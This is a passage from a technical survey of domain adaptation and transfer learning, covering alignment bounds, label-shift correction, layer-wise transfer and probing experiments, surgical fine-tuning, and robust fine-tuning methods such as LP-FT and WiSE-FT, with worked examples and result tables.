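Several researchers have relaxed the requirement of a perfect match. Wu and colleagues require only that no kind of feature be much more common in the target than in the source. The source may still contain features that are rare in the target, so the classes can keep different frequencies. With 50% positives in the source and 90% in the target, allowing features to be up to 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source is enough. For a classifier with a source error of 0.05, the difference in feature frequencies then adds at most 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to the error, compared with the 0.40 penalty from perfect alignment.

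This removes the conflict over class frequencies but does not ensure that target positives are matched with source positives. To ensure that, Wu and colleagues also assume that the features do not change too sharply as the input changes and that the data form suitably connected and separated groups. They report better target accuracy than with standard alignment when class frequencies differ, and similar accuracy otherwise. They also say that guaranteeing the right alignment remains an open problem for all the domain-adversarial methods they know of.

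Another reply is to align each class separately. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey, reports the objection that a single discriminator aligns the domains as a whole without accounting for the separate groups within them. Matching source positives with target positives and source negatives with target negatives would rule out Zhao and colleagues' bad alignment. But the target has no labels, so these methods usually rely on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions. In the interval example, a source classifier that labels everything above −½ positive would give every target input a positive pseudo-label, and half of those labels would be wrong. Class-wise alignment can improve a model that is already mostly right, but it can also reinforce the model's mistakes.

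Label-shift correction deals with class frequencies directly. As *Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture* (2024) describes, earlier methods estimate the target's class frequencies from the model's predictions and its confusion matrix, a table of how often it mistakes each class for another. Suppose that on held-out source data a model calls 90% of positives and 20% of negatives positive, and that it calls 83% of the target positive. If p is the true share of positives in the target, then

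0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.83,

which gives p = 0.9. The developer can then reweight the source or correct the predictions.

The calculation assumes that each class looks the same in both domains, so the model's error rates carry over. If the model recognises only 70% of positives in the target, it will label 65% of the target positive, and the same equation will give p = 0.64 instead of the true 0.9. Classes look different in a game and on a real street, which is why Liu and colleagues aligned the features first.

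Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced another measure of the difference between domains, the discrepancy distance, which works with many kinds of loss and so also covers tasks such as predicting a quantity. Zhao and colleagues proved a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. This difference is easier to interpret than λ, and the bound is sometimes tighter, but a developer without target labels cannot measure the difference either. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that their theorem on the need for a small divergence would still hold if it used Mansour and colleagues' assumption about labels instead of assuming a small λ.

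### Simulating the target

Akdemir (2025), in *Le Cam Distortion*, objects to treating the two domains symmetrically. If the source images are sharp and the target images are blurred, features that look the same in both domains must leave out the detail that only sharp images contain. Akdemir proposes leaving the source intact and learning to simulate the target from it. A developer could add blur and noise to labelled sharp images until they resemble the target images, and train on the result.

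The theory comes from the statistician Lucien Le Cam. The deficiency of the source relative to the target is the smallest error a random transformation can achieve in turning source data into target data. The same transformation must work for every class, without using the examples' labels. Swapping the source and target can change the deficiency, since one can add noise to a clean measurement but cannot recover the clean measurement from a noisy one.

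Akdemir's main theorem states that if the source can simulate the target with error δ, then

R(source) ≤ R(target) + Bδ,

where R is the lowest worst-case risk that any decision rule can achieve and B is the largest possible loss. Akdemir concludes that a guarantee on the source carries over to the target. The inequality runs the other way. It means that someone with sharp images can do about as well as someone with blurred ones, which puts no limit on the error with blurred images.

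A step in the proof gives a more useful guarantee, that a model's risk on real target data exceeds its risk on simulated target data by at most Bδ. But this requires the simulation to be accurate for each class, and Akdemir's method uses unlabelled target data, which can only show whether the simulated images match the target overall. In the interval example, adding 2 to every source input reproduces the target inputs perfectly but gives every one the wrong label. Restricting the simulator to blur and noise makes such a mistake much less likely, but that restriction is again an assumption about the shift.

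Akdemir tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, with the original images as the source and blurred, noisy versions as the target. The comparison included CycleGAN, which learns to translate images in both directions between the domains. Scores are percent accuracy.

| Method | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only training | 81.0 | 17.5 |
| CycleGAN | 46.3 | 34.7 |
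| Akdemir's simulation | 81.2 | 26.5 |

Simulation preserved source accuracy, but CycleGAN did better on the target, and target performance is usually the goal of unsupervised domain adaptation. Akdemir attributes the difference to image compression and downsampling that the simulator did not model, but only blur and noise appear in the description of how the target images were made. The experiment did not include DANN or any other method that applies a domain discriminator to features, so it is weak evidence about the alignment methods criticised in the theory.

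Results on control tasks were mixed. In a simple task with noisy sensors, a controller trained on simulated noise had a return of −25 (higher is better), compared with −49 for one trained only on clean readings and −1,290 for one trained to have matching features. In preliminary tests on Hopper, a harder simulated task, the controller trained only on the source scored 959, while the one with matching features scored 157 and Akdemir's scored 37. Akdemir suggests that learning a simulator can do more harm than good when training time is limited. Akdemir also warns that estimates of deficiency may fail to converge for high-dimensional data such as images, which would make a safety certificate based on them worthless.

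### Which assumptions a developer can check

Theorists can prove which assumptions are sufficient and show that some cannot be dropped. But a developer without target labels can only partly check whether a particular pair of datasets satisfies them. The developer can measure the source error on a held-out set. A domain classifier can show that the domains differ, but if it fails to separate them, it may just be a poor classifier. Estimates of class frequencies depend on each class looking the same in both domains, and the developer cannot estimate λ at all from unlabelled data.

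Pretraining affects the bound mainly through λ. If one linear classifier on the pretrained features does well on both game frames and street photographs, λ is small, and training cannot raise it as long as the features stay frozen. Fine-tuning can raise λ because it changes the features, and a separate theory of feature distortion addresses the damage it can do. Checking whether λ is small for a given set of pretrained features and pair of domains also requires target labels.

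Testing a finished model takes far fewer labels than training one. With 400 randomly chosen, labeled target examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points, and the estimate requires no assumption about how the source and target are related. The estimate applies only to the target the examples came from.

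## Layer experiments: which features carry over to new data

Pretraining helps on new data only if some of what the network learned is still useful there. To find out which parts are, researchers have copied layers from one network into another and trained small classifiers on each layer's output. The usual summary, that early layers learn general features and late layers learn features specific to the original task, is roughly right when the classes change but the photographs stay similar. It needs correcting when the images themselves change, for example through noise or blur.

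### Copying layers from one network to another

The first layer of an image network responds to edges and colours almost regardless of the training photographs and objective. The last layer has one output for each class, so it must depend on the task. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) investigated where between these two layers the features stop being general.

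Yosinski et al. (2014) split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each set. To test the first three layers, for example, they copied them from the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the other five layers on B from random starting weights. If the new network classifies B's images as well as one trained entirely on B, the three copied layers are general, at least with respect to B. They repeated this with one through seven copied layers. Each network took about nine and a half days to train on one graphics processor, so they did only a few runs at each depth.

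If the new network does worse, the copied features may be too specific to A, or separating the layers may have broken what Yosinski and colleagues call fragile co-adaptation. The layers of a network train together, and neurons in one layer can come to rely on neurons in the next in ways that the upper layers cannot relearn on their own. Separating the layers breaks this co-adaptation even if the features are good for the new task.

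To tell the two causes apart, they built a control that they called a "selffer" network. They copied the first layers of the B network, froze them, and retrained the upper layers from random weights on B again. The copied features now come from the right task, so any loss must come from separating the layers. If BnB is the accuracy of a selffer network with n copied layers, AnB the accuracy of a transfer network and "base" the accuracy of the original B network, then

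base − AnB = (base − BnB) + (BnB − AnB).

The first bracket is the performance lost to broken co-adaptation, and the second is the performance lost by using features learned on A. This split assumes that separating the layers does as much harm in the A network as in the B network, which is reasonable when A and B are random halves of the same dataset.

The base accuracy was 62.5%. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. With three to five copied layers, the selffer networks also lost accuracy, especially at layers 4 and 5, and broken co-adaptation accounted for most of the transfer networks' loss. With six or seven copied layers, the selffer networks were almost back to the base accuracy because only one or two layers were left to relearn. The transfer networks stayed further below it, by about 8 percentage points with seven copied layers, so most of their loss came from features specific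 to A. Without the selffer control, the drop at layer 4 would have looked like evidence that features become task-specific halfway up the network.

Random halves of ImageNet are quite similar. The dataset has 13 classes of cat, for example, so each half gets six or seven. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 man-made classes in one set and 449 natural classes in the other, deciding 68 cases by hand (pizza counted as man-made, strawberries as natural). The drop in accuracy with seven copied layers rose to 25 points. Splitting the network that high up had barely lowered accuracy in the random halves, so most of this drop probably comes from the features rather than the split.

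Even features from the dissimilar classes were better than random ones. When the researchers left the first layers with random weights, accuracy fell quickly with one or two such layers and was near chance with three or more. An earlier team had found that random filters did almost as well as trained ones in small networks on Caltech-101. Yosinski and colleagues' network with three random layers failed to train, and they say that other settings might have worked much better.

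They also let the copied layers change during training on B. Fine-tuning removed the selffer networks' loss of accuracy, as one would expect if the layers only needed to adjust together. The fine-tuned transfer networks beat the base by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 points when at least five layers came from A, probably because they had learned from twice as many images. Longer training does not explain the gain, since the fine-tuned selffer networks trained for just as long and the transfer networks still beat them by 1.4 points on average. Because B is a large dataset, this experiment does not show how much transfer helps when labels are scarce, which is when people most often use it.

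All these scores come from held-out images of the same classes and collection as the images that trained the upper layers. The experiment therefore measures transfer to new classes with plenty of labels, but does not measure robustness to distribution shift.

### How much of the benefit comes from features

Copied weights could help for reasons other than the features they compute, such as having a scale that makes training easier. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested this by fine-tuning ImageNet-pretrained networks on scrambled images.

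Researchers cut each target image into square blocks and shuffled them. Large blocks leave parts of objects intact, but single-pixel blocks preserve only the collection of pixel values, so a detector for wheels or faces is useless. If pretraining helps only by supplying visual features, its advantage over random starting weights should shrink as the blocks get smaller.

When the target images were cut into blocks and scrambled, the benefit of pretraining shrank for photographs and clip art. It did not shrink for quickdraw, a set of simple line drawings, although scrambling made that task harder with or without pretraining. As the blocks got smaller, pretrained networks kept learning quickly, while networks with random starting weights slowed down sharply. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that feature reuse matters most when the target looks like the pretraining data, and that pretrained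 weights also carry useful low-level statistics. Therefore, if pretraining helps on an unusual target, that does not prove the target shares features with ImageNet.

Other measurements by Neyshabur and colleagues mostly support the idea that early layers are general. On chest X-rays, they compared features with a similarity score that is 1 when two layers arrange a set of images in the same way and near 0 when the arrangements are unrelated. The original ImageNet network and its fine-tuned version scored 0.62 in the first layer but 0.05 in the last group of layers, so fine-tuning had changed the late features far more. Two separately fine-tuned networks scored 0.67 in the first layer, while two networks trained from scratch scored 0.002, even though the latter were also accurate. The researchers also found that adding noise to the weights did more damage in later layers than in earlier ones.

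Averaging the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights produced a network that worked as well as either one, and sometimes slightly better. Averaging two networks trained from scratch gave much worse results, even when both had started from the same random weights. Pretraining seems to guide later training into one region of good solutions, where the averaged layers still work together.

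Fine-tuning can work as well from an earlier pretraining checkpoint as from the one with the best ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet accuracy jumped at epochs 30 and 60 of pretraining, when the researchers lowered the learning rate, but fine-tuning from just before a jump worked about as well as fine-tuning from just after it. For the line drawings, pretraining beyond about epoch 10 added little to final accuracy, while for photographs and clip art it kept helping until about epoch 60.

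Yosinski and colleagues and Neyshabur and colleagues both trained models on labelled target images and tested them on more of the same kind, so neither experiment tested a model on a kind of image missing from its training.

### Classifiers on intermediate layers

Earlier researchers had argued that when a model fails on shifted data, its last layer of features often still contains what it needs, so retraining the final classifier is enough. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, tested whether earlier layers would do better. They froze pretrained networks, put a linear classifier on the output of each layer, and compared the best earlier layer with the last one.

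In Uselis and Oh's stricter setting, the classifiers learn only from in-distribution data. One dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise hair colour. Hair colour and gender are correlated in the training data, so a network can learn to use gender as a shortcut and then fail on blond men. Uselis and Oh therefore report accuracy on the group on which the model does worst. Waterbirds and MultiCelebA contain similar misleading correlations.

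| Dataset | Classifier on last layer | Classifier on best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 |

These are large gains for a change that needs no new training images. The gains were smaller on other shifts. Mean accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points, depending on the model, on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Accuracy rose by about 2 points on two sets of ImageNet images that test shape recognition, one of silhouettes and one of pictures with misleading textures. It rose by 0.9 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unusual images, and by 0.3 points on ImageNet-R, a set of restyled images.

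In the other setting, the classifiers learn from labelled out-of-distribution images. With plenty of these images, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last layer by 16.8 points on CMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label changes, and by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10-C. For vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and pass them through a stack of similar blocks, the best earlier layer was only 1.1 points better than the last on CMNIST and 1.3 better on CIFAR-10-C, and it was 0.2 points worse on CIFAR-100-C.

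The last layer seems to fail for different reasons on Waterbirds and CMNIST. On Waterbirds, a classifier trained on out-of-distribution images scored 93.9 using the last layer and 94.0 using the layer before it. The last layer therefore contained the necessary information, but a classifier trained only on in-distribution images did not learn to use it. On CMNIST, a classifier using the last layer did much worse even with plenty of out-of-distribution labels, so the layer seems to have lost information, or at least made it unavailable to a linear classifier.

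Uselis and Oh suggest that features from later layers change more when the data shift. To measure this, they took the average distance between training and test examples from the same group, such as blond men, and divided it by the average distance among the training examples. A ratio near 1 means the layer places the test examples among the training examples. For minority groups, the ratio was much further from 1 in the last layer than in intermediate ones. They suggest the network may have memorised the few minority examples in its training data, which leaves the last layer poorly suited to new ones.

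The method still needs some labelled out-of-distribution data, which Uselis and Oh use to choose the layer. The best layer was usually close to the end for Waterbirds but earlier for CelebA. A developer who has no examples of the shift can't choose the layer this way, so the gains in the table don't measure robustness to an unforeseen shift.

*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) offers a more general explanation of why late layers might transfer badly. It hypothesizes that a sufficiently large network splits into an "extractor", whose layers make the classes separable by a linear classifier, and a "tunnel", whose layers compress the extractor's output and make it less useful on other data. The later layers would then add little even for the original task, unlike in a gradual change from general to specific features. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024)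 examines how universal the effect is and notes that tunnel layers may not need to learn at all.

That paper also describes a test of the hypothesis on out-of-distribution data, in which researchers both trained and evaluated classifiers on a different dataset. As in Yosinski and colleagues' experiment, the classifiers are trained with labels from the target dataset, so the test measures how useful the features are for other data, not how a finished model behaves when its inputs change.

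### Language models and the role of training

If late layers specialise, they should specialise in the task the network was trained on, which for most language models is predicting the next word or part of a word. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and the best layer was often around the middle.

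Skean and colleagues also tested five vision models on ImageNet. Four, including a ViT and DINOv2, did best at or near the last layer. The exception was AIM, which is trained autoregressively, by predicting the next patch of an image, and did best in the middle. The researchers concluded that autoregressive training makes middle layers better, whether the data are text or images.

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, object that ImageNet was part of those vision models' pretraining data, so the test involved little or no shift. They took one ViT with ordinary supervised pretraining and trained linear classifiers on its layers for eleven other image sets. The late layers did well on flowers and uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images. On images with reduced contrast or speckle noise, accuracy peaked at an earlier layer and then fell. After they fine-tuned the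 network on each dataset, the last layer performed best.

This is good evidence that late layers specialise even without autoregressive training, and that they specialise in whatever data the network trained on most recently. It is weaker evidence that the size of the shift determines the best depth. Odonnat and colleagues had no direct measure of shift, so they ordered the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning, which also depends on how hard each task is.

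Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, in which they trained and tested more than 144,000 linear classifiers. They used 15 vision models from four families, ranging from 22 million to 7 billion parameters, on 18 image datasets, and nine language models on 24 text classification tasks. They took features from eight places in each transformer block, so a model with 24 blocks has 192 places to put a classifier. The standard choice is the output of the last block.

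For each model and dataset, they report how much the best place improves on the standard one. Among the image datasets, this gain rose with transfer difficulty, defined as the average error of the standard place across all models. The rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 would mean the two orderings agree perfectly.

The correlation partly reflects the scale, because a dataset on which the standard choice already scores 99.6% has almost no room for a gain. The datasets can rank differently by the share of errors removed. For the 307-million-parameter ViT, the best place raised accuracy on flowers from 89.9% to 95.3%, which removes more than half of the errors. On Infograph, a hard set of images taken from infographics, it raised accuracy from 23.9% to 31.1%, a larger gain in points that removes only about 9% of the errors. The researchers chose the best place by its test score, from 192 candidates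 and sometimes with fewer than 2,000 test images, so some of the gain is luck. They describe these figures as upper bounds.

A fixed rule for choosing the layer avoids the second problem. For vision models, Odonnat and colleagues recommend taking features from inside the last block, just after the nonlinear step of its feedforward network, where they have more dimensions than at the block's output. These features beat the standard choice in 63.7% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. For the 307-million-parameter models, the average gain ranged from 0.4 points for DINOv3 to 2.3 for the ViT. They picked the rule after seeing the results on these same datasets, so it still needs testing on new ones.

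Their most direct test of shift used CIFAR-10. They trained the classifiers only on clean images and tested them on images with five types of corruption at three levels of severity. As the corruption got worse, the gain from using the best place in the network grew, and the best depth moved towards earlier layers. Because the training images were all clean, this result concerns robustness and not just how useful the features are for a new dataset. But choosing the best place again required labels for the corrupted images.

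The families with more pretraining gained less from using earlier or different features. Taking features from the best place in the network removed 15.7% of the errors for the supervised ViTs, which were trained on 14 million images, and 7.6% for DINOv3, whose largest model was trained on 1.7 billion. DINOv2 and AIMv2 fell between them, at 12.1% and 10.8%. Model size within a family had no significant effect. One explanation is that a larger pretraining set is more likely to contain images like the target's, so the target is no longer a large shift. But the families also differ in architecture, training objective and data quality, and Odonnat and colleagues say their comparison cannot isolate the cause.

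More pretraining did not help much on RxRx1, which consists of microscope images of cells in 1,139 classes. With the standard choice of features, the 307-million-parameter models scored between 2.1% and 5.1%. Taking features from the best place in the network raised this to between 4.8% and 10.2%. Guessing would give about 0.1%, so the features contain some relevant information, but far too little for a useful linear classifier. Even much larger photograph collections may contain few images that resemble these cells. On such a target, choosing a better layer cannot replace learning new features.

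One of the four families, AIMv2, is autoregressive, so it also tests Skean and colleagues' explanation. The best features in its 307-million-parameter model were not generally in the middle. On seven of the 18 datasets, features from inside the last block improved on the standard choice at least as much as features from anywhere else. This suggests that autoregressive training alone does not determine where the best features are, but it does not refute the explanation, because AIMv2, unlike the earlier AIM, also learns from text paired with images.

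Like Skean and colleagues, Odonnat and colleagues found that the last layer of a language model is a poor default source of features. Their fixed rule for text takes features from about 60% of the way through the model, after a rescaling step and just before the feedforward network. This rule improved average accuracy for all nine models, by 2.0 to 3.5 points. Using the ordinary block output at the same depth changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points. Much of the apparent advantage of middle layers may therefore depend on where within a layer researchers take the features.

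### Retraining one part of the network

The experiments on frozen networks suggest that a developer facing a shift should look for features below the last layers. With a few labelled target images, the developer could instead retrain the part of the network affected by the shift. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that the last layers are often the wrong part to retrain, although the common advice has been to retrain them on the theory that the early layers are general.

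They trained networks on a source dataset, then fine-tuned one block of layers at a time on a small labelled target set while freezing the others. For CIFAR-10, for example, the source had 50,000 clean images and the target set had 1,000 corrupted ones. The table gives percent accuracy on the target.

| Dataset | What changes | No adaptation | All layers tuned | Best single block | Position of best block |
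|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Image corruption | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First |
| ImageNet-C | Image corruption | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First |
| Living-17 | Subtypes within each class | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle |
| Entity-30 | Subtypes within each class | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | Labels permuted | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last |
| Waterbirds | Misleading correlation | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last |
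| CelebA | Misleading correlation | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last |

In Entity-30, for instance, both domains have a "vegetables" class, but the target contains different vegetables from the source. In CIFAR-Flip, the images stay the same and every label y becomes 9 − y, so the network only has to change how it turns its final features into labels.

The results for corrupted images are consistent with those of Yosinski and colleagues. Both of their datasets contained ordinary photographs, so edge detectors learned on one worked on the other. Noise and blur change the pixels those detectors respond to. Whether a layer is general therefore depends on what has changed, and early features can transfer to new classes without transferring to images of different quality.

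A small example from Lee and colleagues' theory shows why the position matters. Take a two-layer network with output v·φ(Bx), where B holds the first layer's weights, v holds the last layer's, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that a corruption turns each input x into Ax, where A is a matrix with an inverse. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ repairs the network completely, because

BA⁻¹(Ax) = Bx.

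Changing only v may not be enough, since the first layer may have discarded information needed to handle the corrupted input. Now suppose that the inputs stay the same but every correct output is multiplied by t. Replacing v with tv solves this, but changing only B may not. For example, if all the numbers in v are positive, the output can never be negative, whatever B is, so the network cannot adapt to a negative t.

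Tuning every layer could in principle make either repair, but with few target examples it can also make the network worse. Lee and colleagues proved that, in some cases with small target sets, tuning only the first layer of a two-layer network reaches zero error while tuning both layers does not. When both change, the last layer adjusts to the few examples and no longer fits the first layer on inputs those examples do not cover. This resembles the broken co-adaptation in Yosinski and colleagues' networks, although here the cause is too little data.

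Tuning only the best block has a modest advantage over tuning all layers in most rows of the table, and the advantage shrinks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images as the number of labelled target images grows. The researchers found the best block by tuning each one and comparing results on held-out target data. They also tried an automatic rule that gives larger updates to layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. This rule matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven datasets but usually fell short of the best single block, as on CIFAR-Flip, where it reached 87.7 compared with 93.8.

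Real shifts are not labelled by type, but Lee and colleagues' two tests of CLIP on WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications, fit the pattern. For tissue images from different hospitals, where lighting varies, tuning only the first layer gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for tuning everything and 86.2% for no tuning. For satellite images of buildings and land use, where the shape and spacing of buildings vary between regions, tuning the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for tuning everything and 36.0% for tuning only the first layer. The exact gaps are uncertain because each result comes from three runs, and the 44.9% result has a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

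The choice of layers can matter even more when the target has no labels. Lee and colleagues tested MEMO, a test-time adaptation method that averages a model's predictions over altered copies of an image and changes the weights to make the average more confident. When they reset the model after every image, tuning all layers worked best, raising accuracy on ImageNet-C from 46.5% to 47.8%. When they kept the changes between images, tuning all layers reduced accuracy to 1.8%, while tuning only the first block raised it from 46.5% to 49.0%.

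## Fine-tuning experiments: how a pretrained model keeps or loses robustness

Lee and colleagues could choose which block of a network to retrain because they had labelled images from the shifted data. But developers often have labels only for source data, and must decide how much of a pretrained model to change without knowing what data it will later be used on. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two standard choices, full fine-tuning and linear probing, on shifted data not used in training.

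### Freezing the features or changing them

Kumar and colleagues took networks with good pretrained features, such as CLIP and MoCo-v2, which learns from images without labels. They trained these networks on six labelled datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. In one pair, the training images showed black bears and sloth bears, and the test images showed brown bears and polar bears. In another, the training satellite images came from North America and the test images came from Africa and Europe. They chose learning rates and stopping points by in-distribution accuracy alone.

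They also tried a combination, LP-FT, which first trains a linear layer on frozen features and then fine-tunes the whole network from there. Ordinary fine-tuning instead starts with a random final layer. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

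Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. It scored 70.6% against 52.4% on ImageNet-R, but only 85.1% against 82.4% on STL, a set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10. The largest gap, 79.7% against 55.5%, was on DomainNet, where the networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning also did worse on new DomainNet sketches, perhaps because there were only about 20,000 training images, so its ID and OOD accuracy were both lower there. Without DomainNet, the average OOD gap shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.0.

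In each comparison, the methods start from the same pretrained weights and learn from the same labelled images, so the difference in accuracy comes from the training method. The comparisons don't measure how often a deployed model would lose accuracy this way, because researchers selected the ten shifts, and one of them, ImageNet-A, consists of images that an earlier network misclassified.

Kumar and colleagues found two exceptions, where full fine-tuning did better than linear probing. The first was when the shift was very small. On CIFAR-10.1, a close replica of CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. The second was when the pretrained features were weaker. With an older MoCo network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10 points lower, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted animal images and linear probing 66%.

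A developer who cannot foresee the shift therefore cannot be sure that freezing the features is right. LP-FT is a safer default. On every shifted dataset with reported margins of error, including CIFAR-10.1, its OOD score was the best or within the margin of error of the best. It clearly lost only on new satellite images from North America, where it scored 51.8 and full fine-tuning scored 56.5.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

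Kumar and colleagues attribute the OOD loss to feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the features in directions that the training data cover but not in others. The effect appears even in a model with two inputs.

Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, so the true weights are (1, 1). The pretrained network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. These feature weights have length 1 and point in the same direction as the true weights. A head v multiplies the feature, so the whole model has weights (vb₁, vb₂). x₂ is 0 in every training example.

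Linear probing keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and fits v so that 0.71v = 1. The solution, v = √2, gives the weights (1, 1). The model is then correct on all inputs, including those with a nonzero x₂, which were absent from its training data.

Now fine-tune everything, starting from v = 0. If the average of x₁² is 1, the training loss is

L = (vb₁ − 1)².

The loss does not contain b₂, so b₂ stays at 0.71. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the other two numbers change as

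dv/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1)b₁ and db₁/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1)v.

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b₁ makes the right-hand sides equal, so v² and b₁² always grow at the same rate. Their difference, v² − b₁², therefore keeps its starting value of 0 − ½ = −½. Training ends when vb₁ = 1. Putting b₁² = v² + ½ into v²b₁² = 1 gives

v⁴ + ½v² − 1 = 0,

so v² ≈ 0.78, v ≈ 0.88 and b₁ ≈ 1.13. The final weights are (0.88 × 1.13, 0.88 × 0.71), or about (1, 0.62).

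The fine-tuned model has no training error, but it gives 0.62 for the input (0, 1), where the right answer is 1. Because b₁ grew, the head could stop growing before it reached √2, and b₂ did not compensate. Stopping early would not help, since the second weight climbs steadily from 0 to 0.62 and so is always further from 1 earlier in training. Smaller steps would not help either, because gradient flow is already the limit of infinitely small steps.

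LP-FT starts from v = √2. The training error is already zero, so every gradient is zero and the weights stay at (1, 1).

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good and the shifted inputs reach outside the span of the training inputs, fine-tuning from a random or zero head does worse on the shifted inputs than linear probing throughout training. If the features have some error, fine-tuning does better on in-distribution data because, unlike linear probing, it can correct the features. Their proof for LP-FT covers only perfect features, for which linear probing alone would be enough, so the evidence for using LP-FT in practice is experimental.

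The researchers also looked for distortion in real networks. When they chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the shifted data, full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%, so stopping too late does not explain the gap. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of ID examples by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD examples by 0.0167. The theory predicts that OOD features move less, but here they moved only 11% less, whereas in the two-input model the features of inputs along the second axis do not move at all. With LP-FT, the features moved less than a tenth as far as with fine-tuning.

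### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning on examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the model picks the caption whose features best match the image. Zero-shot CLIP is unusually robust, probably because its pretraining data are so varied, and fine-tuning on ImageNet removes some of that robustness.

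Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, recovered it with a method called WiSE-FT. They fine-tune CLIP as usual and then average each weight of the original model, θ₀, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned one, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

The result is a single network of the same size, so running it takes no extra compute. These are the accuracies of a large CLIP model on ImageNet and its average accuracies across five shifted versions of ImageNet.

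| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Only the final layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned, then averaged (α = 0.5) | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beat both the original and the fine-tuned model on both measures. Averaging also helped where the original model was poor. Zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on satellite images and wildlife photographs from WILDS, yet averaging raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy under shift by 3.5 points on the satellite images and 6.2 points on the wildlife photographs.

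Wortsman and colleagues also found that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how much robustness a model has lost. Two ten-epoch runs with learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets, a gap that a developer choosing the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy would miss. Averaging makes the choice of learning rate matter much less, and trying another α requires no retraining. Finding the best α for a particular target requires labelled target data, so the researchers recommend 0.5 by default.

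In the simplest case, fine-tuning changes only the final layer, and the averaged model's class scores are exactly the average of the two models' scores. Suppose that, for a sketch of a lemon, the zero-shot model scores "lemon" 5 points above "orange" and the fine-tuned model scores "orange" 2 points above "lemon". The averaged model then scores "lemon" 1.5 points above "orange". Averaging helps only if the two models make different mistakes and each is more confident on the data it handles better. Wortsman and colleagues found that the models did make different mistakes, and that the fine-tuned model had the larger gap between its top two scores on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model had the larger gap under shift.

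When all layers have changed, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging outputs. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that averaging weights still works because fine-tuning stays within a region of good solutions. Neyshabur and colleagues had found that networks fine-tuned from the same weights share such a region. Accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. This does not explain why accuracy under shift should peak partway along the line, and the researchers leave that question open.

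*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports a case where α = 0.5 was not close to the best choice. The model had been fine-tuned differently, which may have moved its weights out of the shared region. Many pretrained models have no zero-shot classifier to average with. For these, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages a linear-probed model with an LP-FT model instead.

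### Newer tests on vision-language and robot models

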